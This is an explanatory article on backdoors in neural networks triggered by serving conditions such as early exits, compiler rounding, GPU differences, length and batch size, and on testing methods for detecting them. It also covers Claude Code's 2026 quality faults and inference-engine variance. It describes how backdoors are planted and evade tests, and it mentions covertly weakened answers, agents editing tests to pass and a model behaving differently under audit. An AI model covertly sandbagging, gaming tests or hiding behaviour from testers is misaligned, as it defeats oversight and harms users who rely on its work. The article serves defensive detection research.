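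The operator of an early-exit network can meet a compute budget by adjusting the confidence threshold. In an invented example, a network has three exits that use 1, 2 and 4 units of computation, and the budget is an average of 2 units per picture. With a threshold of 95%, 20% of pictures might stop at the first exit, 30% at the second and 50% at the last, for an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.8 units. This is over budget, so the operator lowers the threshold to 80%. Now 50% stop at the first exit, 30% at the second and 20% at the last, and the average falls to 1.9 units.

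If a triggered picture reaches 90% confidence in the attacker's label at the first two exits, it continues past both exits under the higher threshold and gets a normal label at the end. Under the lower threshold, it stops at the first exit with the attacker's label. The backdoor would then seem to respond to the budget, although the network has no information about the budget. This is still a prediction, because Dong and colleagues varied the position of the first exit but did not report how the attack's success changed with the threshold. Running the same triggered pictures at a range of thresholds would be an easy way to test it.

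Their attack depends on the victim adding exits to a finished image classifier. In a language model with early exits, each token would normally have its own exit. If such a model had a similar backdoor, the payload might affect only the tokens that exited early, so a reply could mix normal and malicious text.

### Compiled models

A deep-learning compiler translates a model into code that runs quickly on a particular chip. It often merges several operations into one. For instance, it can replace (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding may make their results differ.

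Chen, Peng and colleagues asked in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (September 2025) whether an attacker could use these differences. They first compared ordinary image classifiers before and after compilation with three widely used compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime). The outputs always differed, but only by about a millionth or less. None of the 100 test pictures in each setting received a different label, which explains why engineers tend to treat compilation as harmless.

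The attack uses the activation functions between a network's layers to turn a numerical difference of a millionth into a changed answer. Many of these functions output zero below a cutoff and a positive number above it. The attacker designs a pattern that, when added to a picture, brings certain values in the early layers so close to the cutoff that rounding leaves them below it in the original model but above it in the compiled one. The attacker then trains the later layers to respond to this difference with a chosen label.

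Chen and colleagues tested six models with the three compilers, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Before compilation, the pattern produced the attacker's label no more often than chance, and four detectors found no backdoor. After compilation, the attack success rate was 100%. The original and compiled models agreed on every clean picture. The attack also transferred to compilers and hardware it had not targeted, and it worked on some language-processing models.

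This success rate is striking for such a small signal. The pattern helps the attacker by recreating the near-tie in every picture it appears in, so the payload gives any picture with the pattern the chosen label. In principle, the same trick might work for a cache hit, with a phrase in the prompt in place of the pattern.

The researchers also searched for similar behaviour in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which nobody had tampered with. One had more than 220 million downloads. They looked for inputs where the two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, then removed unimportant parts of each input to isolate the features responsible. In 31 of the models, they recovered what they call a natural trigger, a set of features that makes the prediction change after compilation.

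Nobody planted backdoors in these 31 models. Every classifier has boundaries between its answers, and a search designed to find inputs on a boundary should often succeed, so the number may depend as much on the search as on the models. Nobody chose the answer that the model switches to, either, so an outsider could use such an input to cause an error but would have little control over which one.

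### Hardware as the trigger

The backdoors that Möller and colleagues described in February 2026 need only a change of GPU, not compression or compilation. The researchers imagine a company that develops an image classifier on one kind of GPU and runs it for customers on another. If a customer reports a wrong label, the developers run the same picture on their own machines and get the right label.

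The attack has two steps. The attacker first retrains the model slightly so that the chosen picture lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, with a penalty for changing the weights more than necessary. Ordinary training can do this on a single GPU, but it cannot make the two GPUs produce different labels, because rounding differences do not vary smoothly with the weights. In the second step, the attacker therefore makes many slightly different copies of the model and keeps one that labels the picture differently on the two GPUs. Some of the copies are mathematically identical to the original and differ only in the order in which they add numbers.

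The researchers tested three classifiers on five Nvidia GPU set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided into smaller virtual GPUs, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They made 100 attempts for each pair of set-ups, using different pictures. The success rate was above 94% for every pair except the ordinary and divided A100 with ResNet-18. Those two produced bit-identical results, so the attacker had no difference to exploit. The other two classifiers did produce different results in the two A100 modes. Half of the altered models kept at least 99.8% of the original's performance.

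The attack weakens quickly as the attacker adds pictures, since each one needs its own near-tie. It succeeded more than half the time with up to four pictures in the same model, but was ineffective with larger sets. The pictures were unrelated, so similar ones might be easier.

Most of these attacks succeeded at 32 bits, the most precise format in the study, although earlier work had suggested higher numerical precision as a remedy for hardware differences. The team also says an attacker can make the backdoors withstand small changes to the picture and to the batch size. The team reports better results from several other defences.

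These results concern a few chosen inputs to image classifiers. The attack does not train a model to misbehave whenever it runs on an H100, as a sleeper agent misbehaves in a chosen year. That would require a rounding difference that the model could detect across many inputs, and Möller and colleagues did not look for one. The closest result is the compiler attack, which works on any picture, but only if the attacker adds a pattern to it.

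## Ordinary serving changes that resemble a trigger

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to the product. The changes involved latency, cache state and a length limit, which an attacker might consider as triggers, but there was no backdoor. The models worked normally for developers who called them directly through the API.

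| Change | In effect | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Fewer output tokens | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

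### From the operating condition to the model's behaviour

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code's screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster at medium effort on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made medium the default. Claude Code then sent the lower effort value with each request, and the model thought less before answering. The model had no information about the delays that led to the change. Anthropic added several notices reminding users that they could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on the default.

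The problem with idle sessions in Claude Code began with the prompt cache. Claude Code normally resends the model's earlier reasoning on every turn so that the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour's pause, the cached prompt has expired, and reprocessing a long conversation takes a lot of compute. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gives the extreme case of a user with 900,000 tokens in context, whose next message would use up a significant part of their allowance. Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning from the first request after a long pause.

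Because of a bug, Claude Code kept removing the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. The model could still read its earlier edits and commands, but not its reasons for them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model kept working, but it repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

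Each deletion changed the prompt's text, which made the model forgetful and also stopped the prompt from matching the stored version. The cache misses therefore accompanied the forgetfulness but did not cause it. An investigator with only the server logs could easily have suspected a backdoor triggered by a cache miss, because the misbehaviour started after a pause long enough to empty the cache, and later requests in the same session kept missing it. Anthropic believes these extra misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

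The word limits came with the release of Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. The extra text helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more. The model could read this instruction, unlike an output limit enforced by the server. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the models' code worse, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not explain why. Perhaps the models had been working through problems partly in the text between tool calls, and 25 words left too little room.

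InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who reported that the instruction was still there after Anthropic had announced its removal, and who improved the output with a script that countered it. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five suspected problems at once, so its success is weak evidence about the word limits in particular.

### Why the faults were hard to pin down

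A developer who had manually chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. A colleague on the default setting might have seen less careful work from early March and, from March 26, also found that the model forgot earlier parts of a session after a long break. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes was active. Complaints from different users and dates would have shown little agreement about what was wrong or when.

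Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, these symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although that explanation does not confirm every claim in the audit. We cannot tell from a general decline like this how much each change contributed.

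Anthropic's tests did not prevent these problems, for several reasons. They had detected a small loss from medium effort, but the company judged the shorter waits worth it. The bug in clearing old reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of software test. Two unrelated changes then hid it from the engineers looking for it. One was an experiment with message queuing on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested builds meant for the public. Anthropic had tested the word limits for weeks, but on too narrow a set of evaluations.

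Users supplied much of the evidence Anthropic needed, including specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The company still took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the forgetfulness. When it later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Engineers identified the word limits by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect.

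### How much serving software changes results

A 3% drop is hard to notice partly because changing the serving software can move the same model's score by as much. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five widely used inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its replies. They compared the results with those from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Every run used 16-bit weights, temperature 0, one request at a time and the same kind of GPU. The benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), factual questions (SimpleQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

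Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the highest and lowest score was about 3.3 points. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model that scored 78.5% on GSM8K with Transformers and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Those two programs gave different answers to 27% of the questions, so some of the changes must have cancelled out in the score.

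The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. The table shows how some of these corrections changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Correction | Model and engine | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hidden start token | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | +8.3 | +4.6 |
| Remove a hidden start token | DeepSeek R1 7B, Ollama | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Remove a hidden start token | DeepSeek R1 7B, LMDeploy | +4.7 | 0 |
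| Turn off the repetition penalty | DeepSeek R1 7B, Ollama | +11.7 | +1.5 |
| Turn off prompt caching | DeepSeek R1 7B, Ollama | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Change how the engine breaks ties | DeepSeek R1 7B, LMDeploy | +0.1 | −3.5 |

The first four rows concern software defaults. Ollama added a token marking the start of the text even when the researchers had already formatted the prompt, so the model received a different input. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the sampler less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared. This penalty is a poor setting for mathematics because a chain of reasoning has to repeat the same numbers. Removing the start token and removing the penalty each raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score. The two separate gains add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap of 16.6, so the two problems probably overlap.

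The last two rows concern numerical details. Prompt caching affects rounding, as in the earlier FP16 comparisons. Ties arise because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to separate some tokens' scores, and LMDeploy picks whichever tied token its parallel hardware returns. These corrections did not shift scores in a consistent direction. Each 3.5-point change on GPQA is a net difference of only seven answers, because the benchmark has 198 questions.

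Safety results can also vary between engines. The attack success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts against the DeepSeek model differed by 8.9 points, and Pape and colleagues did not trace that difference to a particular setting.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tried to divide the variation between its sources. They ran three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, in five software frameworks, using four benchmarks of factual knowledge and two of social bias. With sampling off and the settings matched, the variance in scores between frameworks was 0.00074. It rose to 0.00190 with sampling on and each framework using its own defaults. By this estimate, the framework itself accounts for about 39% of the variance that a user sees with default settings.

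Rounding does not explain all of that 39%. LangChain ran the same Llama weights on the same underlying engine as the reference, but scores differed by an average of 0.049 on the common 0-to-1 scale because it handled prompts differently. Rounding is a more plausible explanation for the Qwen model in vLLM, where the average difference was 0.025. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this difference to vLLM's own calculation routines.

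The frameworks' default output limits differed widely. vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and the Hugging Face frameworks after 20, while Ollama had no limit. When the researchers set the limit to 256 everywhere and left the other defaults alone, Gemma's average difference from the reference on factual benchmarks fell from 0.042 to 0.004, and Qwen's from 0.047 to 0.008. Llama's rose from 0.079 to 0.095, so length was not the only factor. A tester could still mistake the pattern in Gemma and Qwen for behaviour triggered by a token limit, although the models never received the limit as input and it may only have cut off some answers.

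As in the other study, individual answers changed more often than one would expect from the scores. In the worst case, switching framework or settings changed whether Llama's answer counted as correct on 48% of the items in one benchmark, while the figure for Gemma never exceeded 13%. Because this background rate varies so much between models, a tester would need to measure it for each model tested. Neither study covered a busy commercial service, where batching, routing and unannounced updates add variation.

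### Telling a fault from a backdoor

A fault usually makes a model worse at its task, whereas most of the backdoors described so far produce a particular payload, such as a stolen password or a chosen label. The changes to Claude Code left it doing the same work with less reasoning, less memory or fewer words, and did not add a new goal. Finding the same purposeful action on many different tasks, and only under one operating condition, is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than finding a lower score.

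Serving faults can produce surprisingly specific output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025. In one, a misconfigured server assigned high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, which made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The output served no purpose and varied from case to case.

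Another of those faults had something like a batch-size trigger. The servers used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens quickly, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so it could disappear under inspection, much like a backdoor designed to evade testing.

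General degradation can also be deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy after researchers objected. This was not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the trigger was the subject of the request rather than an operational signal, and Anthropic had published the policy. But an affected user would have seen only a mediocre answer. According to the system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even if every affected answer had been useless, the average success rate would have fallen by at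 most about 0.03 percentage points.

In November, users again accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. The complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Anthropic denied the accusation and attributed some of the reports to an overcautious model (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026). Poor answers alone could not have shown whether the accusation was true, because caution, a serving fault and deliberate weakening can all produce them.

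Restoring the deleted context gives better evidence than starting a new session. If Claude Code stops being forgetful when a tester puts the deleted reasoning back, the missing text was probably the cause. A new session also resets the conversation's length and number of turns, which would deactivate a backdoor triggered by either and hide learned behaviour such as Sonnet 4.5's hurried work near its context limit. Putting the reasoning back makes the conversation longer, so a backdoor that fires above a length threshold should remain active.

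The result could still mislead the tester if an attacker had trained the model to misbehave whenever its earlier reasoning was missing. Such a trigger is possible because the model's input shows whether the reasoning is there. Restoring the text would stop both the payload and ordinary forgetfulness, so the tester would have to tell them apart by what the model did while the text was missing.

Running the same weights and input on another server distinguishes many serving faults from backdoors in the weights. A date or length trigger should work on any server, whereas Claude Code's problems did not affect the API. But the tester has to confirm that the weights are the same. Reddit users quoted by InfoQ complained that Claude Code handed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that only detailed logs showed when this happened. If a tester reran one of those tasks on Opus, the change of model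 would look like a serving fault.

Some backdoors also stop working when the same weights run in a different setup. A backdoor triggered by quantisation may vanish in another number format, and the one in *Capacity Overflow* depends on the attacker's inference code. Pape and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, *Floatdoor* and *VLMSysTrojan*, that use numerical differences between platforms to activate backdoors in language and vision-language models. With any of these backdoors, if the behaviour didn't appear on a second server, that would wrongly suggest that the first server was faulty.

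The opposite error is also possible, because two servers can share a fault. Both Ollama and LMDeploy added the hidden start token to the DeepSeek model's prompts. Someone who saw poor math results in Ollama and switched to LMDeploy would have found the score still about five points below the Transformers result, and might have blamed the weights. Comparing the exact tokens each engine sent to the model would have exposed the mistake.

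## Testing a model across operating conditions

A differential test runs the same inputs under two operating conditions and compares the model's behaviour. It suits backdoor testing because a tester often can't say in advance what the right output is. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the test oracle problem in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. The model's behaviour under one condition becomes the reference for its behaviour under the other. The test can't reveal the backdoor if the trigger is present in both conditions or in neither, so most of the effort goes into choosing the conditions.

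### The search procedure

Suppose a company has downloaded an agent model, tested it and quantised it, and now plans to offer it to customers. The search for a backdoor starts with a list of every signal that differs between the tests and the planned service. The easiest way to make it is to log one complete request from the tests and one from the service. Each log should contain the exact tokens the model received, including any date, budget or effort value that the serving software added. It should also record the engine version, number format, chip, batch size and number of cached tokens.

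The tester then uses the same prompts, word for word, in every condition. The prompts should resemble customers' real work and give the model a chance to misbehave. An agent with no access to passwords can't steal them, and the models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote insecure code only when asked for code.

The tester starts from the settings of the original tests and changes one signal at a time. If the number format and the engine changed together, either could explain any difference. Some signals are hard to isolate. For example, a lower effort setting makes the model write less, which can shorten the conversation history on later turns. Replaying a fixed history avoids this.

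Testers should measure accuracy, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues' password-stealing agent did its advertised job better than the original model, and one of AgentQ's payloads was a marker inside an otherwise correct tool call. Testers should also count specific events, such as tool calls nobody asked for, secrets in the output, security holes in code, edits to the tests and refusals of harmless requests. An agent should run in a sandbox that records all the actions it attempts, because its reply may omit them.

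Testers also have to run the model more than once under each condition to see how much its behaviour varies when the settings stay the same. Pape and colleagues averaged results over twelve random seeds for every configuration. They warn that repetition measures the variation within one engine but does not remove a systematic difference between two engines.

Finally, the tester checks whether any difference also appears on prompts that weren't used to find it. If it does, restoring that one signal to its original value should stop the behaviour. The tester still has to rule out an ordinary fault, for instance by asking whether the behaviour would serve anyone's purpose.

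### Sweeping length and separating it from turns

Length is hard to test on its own because adding text usually adds meaning. If the short prompt is a question and the long one is the same question after a 60,000-token contract, the contract's content might change the model's behaviour. A better sweep keeps the question and the passage needed to answer it identical and at the same distance from the end of the input, and puts unrelated text of a similar kind before them. Using several fillers at each length helps to separate length from content, because a length trigger should fire with all of them, while a trigger word hidden in one filler would affect only that one.

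A tester can find a threshold with few tests by repeatedly doubling the length from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Once the behaviour differs between two lengths, the tester can keep halving the interval between them, which narrows a gap of 64,000 tokens to 500 in seven steps. Each step needs several runs because a learned threshold is not sharp.

Doubling the length each time would probably miss a backdoor that fires only between 70,000 and 71,000 tokens. If the tester draws each length at random from the range up to 128,000 tokens, each run has a 1,000/128,000 chance (about 0.8%) of falling in that band. Over 300 runs, the chance that at least one does is about 90%. Random sampling would still almost certainly miss a backdoor tied to one exact length.

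To separate length from turn count, the tester can divide the same text into different numbers of messages. A first test needs only four conversations: 8,000 tokens in 2 turns, 8,000 in 16 turns, 64,000 in 2 turns and 64,000 in 16 turns. A backdoor with a length threshold between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens appears in both long conversations, while one with a threshold between 2 and 16 turns appears in both 16-turn conversations. A backdoor that needs both conditions appears only in the last conversation. The markers between speakers add tokens, so the tester has to count tokens after formatting.

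The earlier replies in these conversations should be fixed text, preferably from a run without misbehaviour, because a payload in the history could itself become a cue. The tester should request a fresh reply at every turn. A tester who checked only the ninth turn would miss a backdoor like Lu and colleagues' first one, which fired on even-numbered turns.

### How many runs a clean result needs

If the payload appears with probability p on each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099. So if the payload never appears in 300 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. For other large n, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n.

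The runs have to be independent. Running one prompt 300 times at temperature 0 may produce much the same answer each time, so it is better to use 300 different prompts. The 1% then refers to the rate across prompts of that kind.

Most of the planted backdoors described so far fire far more often than 1% of the time. If a payload appears on half of the triggered runs, five runs are enough, because the chance of not seeing it in any of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A tester looking for a reliable backdoor should therefore try many settings a few times each. Accidental behaviour, such as hurried work on a low budget, may be much less regular and needs more runs per setting.

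### Covering combinations of signals

Suppose the company wants to test six lengths, four conversation depths, three batch sizes, two cache states, three effort levels and three number formats. That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 388,800 runs.

Software testers use covering arrays to reduce the number of tests. Each row of the array is a test, each column is a setting, and any t columns contain every possible combination of their values at least once. Kuhn and colleagues show an array that covers every three-way combination of ten on-off settings in 13 tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to try everything. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) explains that when settings have different numbers of values, the array needs at least as many rows as the product of the t largest of those numbers. For example, if the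 two largest are 6 and 4, covering every pair takes at least 6 × 4 = 24 tests.

The design below reaches that minimum. Each cell is one test and gives the batch size, effort level, bits per weight and cache state.

| Tokens | 1 turn | 4 turns | 9 turns | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1, low, 16, hit | 16, high, 8, miss | 128, medium, 4, hit | 1, low, 16, miss |
| 4,000 | 16, medium, 16, miss | 128, low, 8, hit | 1, high, 4, miss | 16, medium, 16, hit |
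| 16,000 | 128, high, 16, hit | 1, medium, 8, miss | 16, low, 4, hit | 128, high, 16, miss |
| 32,000 | 1, low, 8, miss | 16, high, 4, hit | 128, medium, 16, miss | 1, low, 8, hit |
| 64,000 | 16, medium, 4, hit | 128, low, 16, miss | 1, high, 8, hit | 16, medium, 4, miss |
| 128,000 | 128, high, 8, miss | 1, medium, 4, hit | 16, low, 16, miss | 128, high, 8, hit |

With 300 runs per cell, this design takes 7,200 runs. It compares with the alternatives as follows.

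| Design | Settings | Runs at 300 each | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal at a time | 16 | 4,800 | Each value, with everything else at the baseline |
| All pairs | 24 | 7,200 | Every pair of values |
| All triples | At least 72 | At least 21,600 | Every combination of three values |
| Full grid | 1,296 | 388,800 | Every combination |

The pairwise design would miss many triggers that need three conditions. Large batches and 4-bit weights occur together in only one test, where the conversation has 1,000 tokens. A backdoor that also needed more than 10,000 tokens would never fire during testing. There are 795 possible combinations of three values, and each test covers 20, so 24 tests can cover at most 480.

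Kuhn and colleagues report that ordinary software failures rarely need so many conditions. In one NASA database application, 67% of failures needed only one value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. But they warn that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance. For the company's grid, covering every combination of four values would take at least 216 settings, and covering all six would take the full grid.

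These figures describe accidental faults, but an attacker can make a trigger depend on as many conditions as the model can learn. A better precedent is the search for Trojans, malicious circuits hidden in computer chips. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022), by Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, describes a method that is guaranteed, under certain assumptions, to locate any Trojan in an encryption circuit if the Trojan's trigger pattern has a length of eight or less. This shows that covering arrays can work against deliberate triggers. However, the circuit's possible inputs were known in advance, and a model's possible operating conditions may not be.

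A secret word is much harder to cover. AgentQ requires a phrase as well as a quantised model, and Wen and colleagues trained a backdoor that required both a word and a certain length. If the test prompts don't contain the secret word or phrase, even testing the full grid won't reveal the backdoor. The company could add 100 suspicious phrases as a seventh column, but the pairwise minimum would rise to 100 × 6 = 600 settings, and the tests would still cover only the phrases the company had thought of.

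The full grid may be the better choice for a backdoor that fires reliably and needs no secret word. With five runs per setting, it takes 6,480 runs, slightly fewer than the pairwise design takes with 300 runs per setting.

### Paired comparisons and false alarms

Using the same prompts in both conditions makes a real difference easier to detect. In an invented example, a coding agent edits the tests instead of fixing the code on 52 of 200 tasks with a small stated budget and on 42 with a large one. If the two conditions used separate sets of tasks, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time.

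The paired results are more informative. Suppose the agent cheated under both budgets on 40 tasks, only under the small budget on 12, and only under the large one on two. Only the 14 tasks where the results differed help show whether the budget mattered. If it had no effect, each of those tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12–2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, requires results for each prompt, which is one reason Pape and colleagues ask researchers to publish them.

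A tester who makes many comparisons will see some unlikely results by chance. In the company's example, changing one signal at a time gives 15 comparisons with the baseline, or 150 tests if ten behaviours are measured. Even if no signal had any effect, seven or eight of those tests would be significant at the usual 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.03%. The 12–2 split does not meet this threshold, and neither would 13–1, but 14–0 would.

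A result that is not significant after the correction may still be worth pursuing. The tester can repeat that one comparison on new prompts, where the ordinary 5% threshold applies. Clean results need a similar adjustment. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in all 24 cells at once, the company would need 615 clean runs in each. A single attempt to send a password to a stranger deserves an investigation, regardless of statistical significance.

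### Testing whether two endpoints behave alike

Counting particular events works only if the tester has some idea what the payload might be. A more general approach compares all the replies from two endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, testing whether P and Q, the distributions of the two endpoints' replies to the same prompts, could be the same.

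They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which their tokens match, and call this k. They then calculate

MMD = E[k(two replies from P)] + E[k(two replies from Q)] − 2E[k(one reply from each)].

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when replies from the same endpoint resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other endpoint. To check whether a value is larger than expected by chance, the tester can pool the replies, divide them at random into two groups, recalculate the MMD and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an MMD at least as large as the original value.

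With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected quantisation and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues also audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions, to avoid penalising an acceptable format.

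A company could use the same test to compare its service at quiet and busy times, or before and after quantisation, but the test would probably miss a rare payload. For a prompt with a one-word answer, if the model says "yes" 90% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, the MMD is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If a payload replaces "yes" in 1% of replies, the MMD is only 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. Counting the payload directly is far more sensitive when the tester can recognise it.

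The test can also raise false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving frameworks. In its experiments with smaller quantised models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the rate at which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag identical models. Gao and colleagues reported much better results, so a tester should first try the method on a copy with a known change.

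The provider may also replace the model during a long test. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

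One method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. If their scores differ by g, the higher-scoring token is e^(g/τ) times as likely as the other at temperature τ. A gap of 0.01 makes it only 1.01 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 times as likely at 0.001. At such a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can shift the model from choosing each token about half the time to choosing one almost every time.

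Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by trying short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that give more than one answer. Three samples from each of five prompts are then enough for a regular check. A tester could run these 15 queries before and after each session and discard sessions in which the model seems to have changed. The queries can't identify what changed. They also don't work on every endpoint. In a wider search, 22% of the 131 endpoints yielded no suitable prompts, and two hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

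Token probabilities reveal even smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities for one token. However, only 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities.

### The deployed version and deterministic modes

Dardini and colleagues conclude from their quantisation attacks that a security check must cover the final deployed configuration. For the company, this means testing the quantised weights together with the adapter, prompt template, serving code and kind of chip that customers will use. If it changes the quantiser or updates the engine, it should repeat the affected comparisons.

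The company also has to record the configuration, or it won't know when the configuration has changed. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the engine and its version, the exact model file, the precision, the hardware, the sampling settings and the way the software formats prompts. Researchers often omit these details. Among 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

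Deterministic inference can help testers explain a difference they have found. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores for the next token. If a behaviour depends on batch size in normal operation but disappears in such a system, rounding is the likely cause. If it still depends on batch size, the server may be changing something larger, such as the capacity of its experts.

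A setting labelled "deterministic" may still give different results for the same request. *Vosti* tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode while varying the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and the reuse of cached prompt prefixes. Both modes produced mismatches. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding the work so that each stage always has the same shape, which lets the server keep some faster routines while preventing other users' requests from affecting the result. Before relying on any such mode, the tester should send the same request in different batches and compare the scores.

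Deterministic tests can't replace tests in normal operation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing determinism forced its whole batch through slower routines and cut throughput by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly use determinism for debugging. If customers will use the faster routines, a backdoor triggered by the rounding in those routines could stay inactive during a deterministic test. The company should search for backdoors in the normal mode and use the deterministic mode to investigate what it finds.

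### What an outside tester can control

A customer or independent auditor who has only the public interface can set some signals and has to infer others.

| Signal | What an outside tester can do |
|---|---|
| Length and turns | Set them, although a hidden system prompt adds an unknown number of tokens |
| Date, stated budget and effort | Set them where the service allows it, although the provider may add its own text |
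| Cache state | Repeat a prompt to encourage a hit, or wait for the entry to expire |
| Batch size | Guess from the time of day |
| Number format, chip and engine | Compare the replies with those of a local copy, if the weights are public |

A tester can force a cache miss by waiting for the cached prompt to expire. This keeps the text the same, unless the provider adds the current time to it. Changing the first words of the prompt would also force a miss, but the model would receive different text. To test batch size, the tester can assign prompts at random to quiet and busy hours. A tester who ran all the quiet tests in one week and all the busy ones in the next could mistake the effect of a model update for an effect of load.

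Pape and colleagues advise outside testers to save the provider's name, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting and any system fingerprint included in the response. A tester who uses a router such as OpenRouter should also record which provider handled each request, because two requests in the same comparison may have gone to different providers.

The test settings can also affect the result by making the test obvious. The Gemma model in *ContextBench* gave wrong answers when a log showed an audit in progress, and an attacker could train a backdoor to stay inactive when a conversation looks artificial. Several of the 24 tests might look artificial. A 1,000-token conversation with 16 turns has only about 60 tokens per turn, and few customers would put 128,000 tokens of filler before a simple question.

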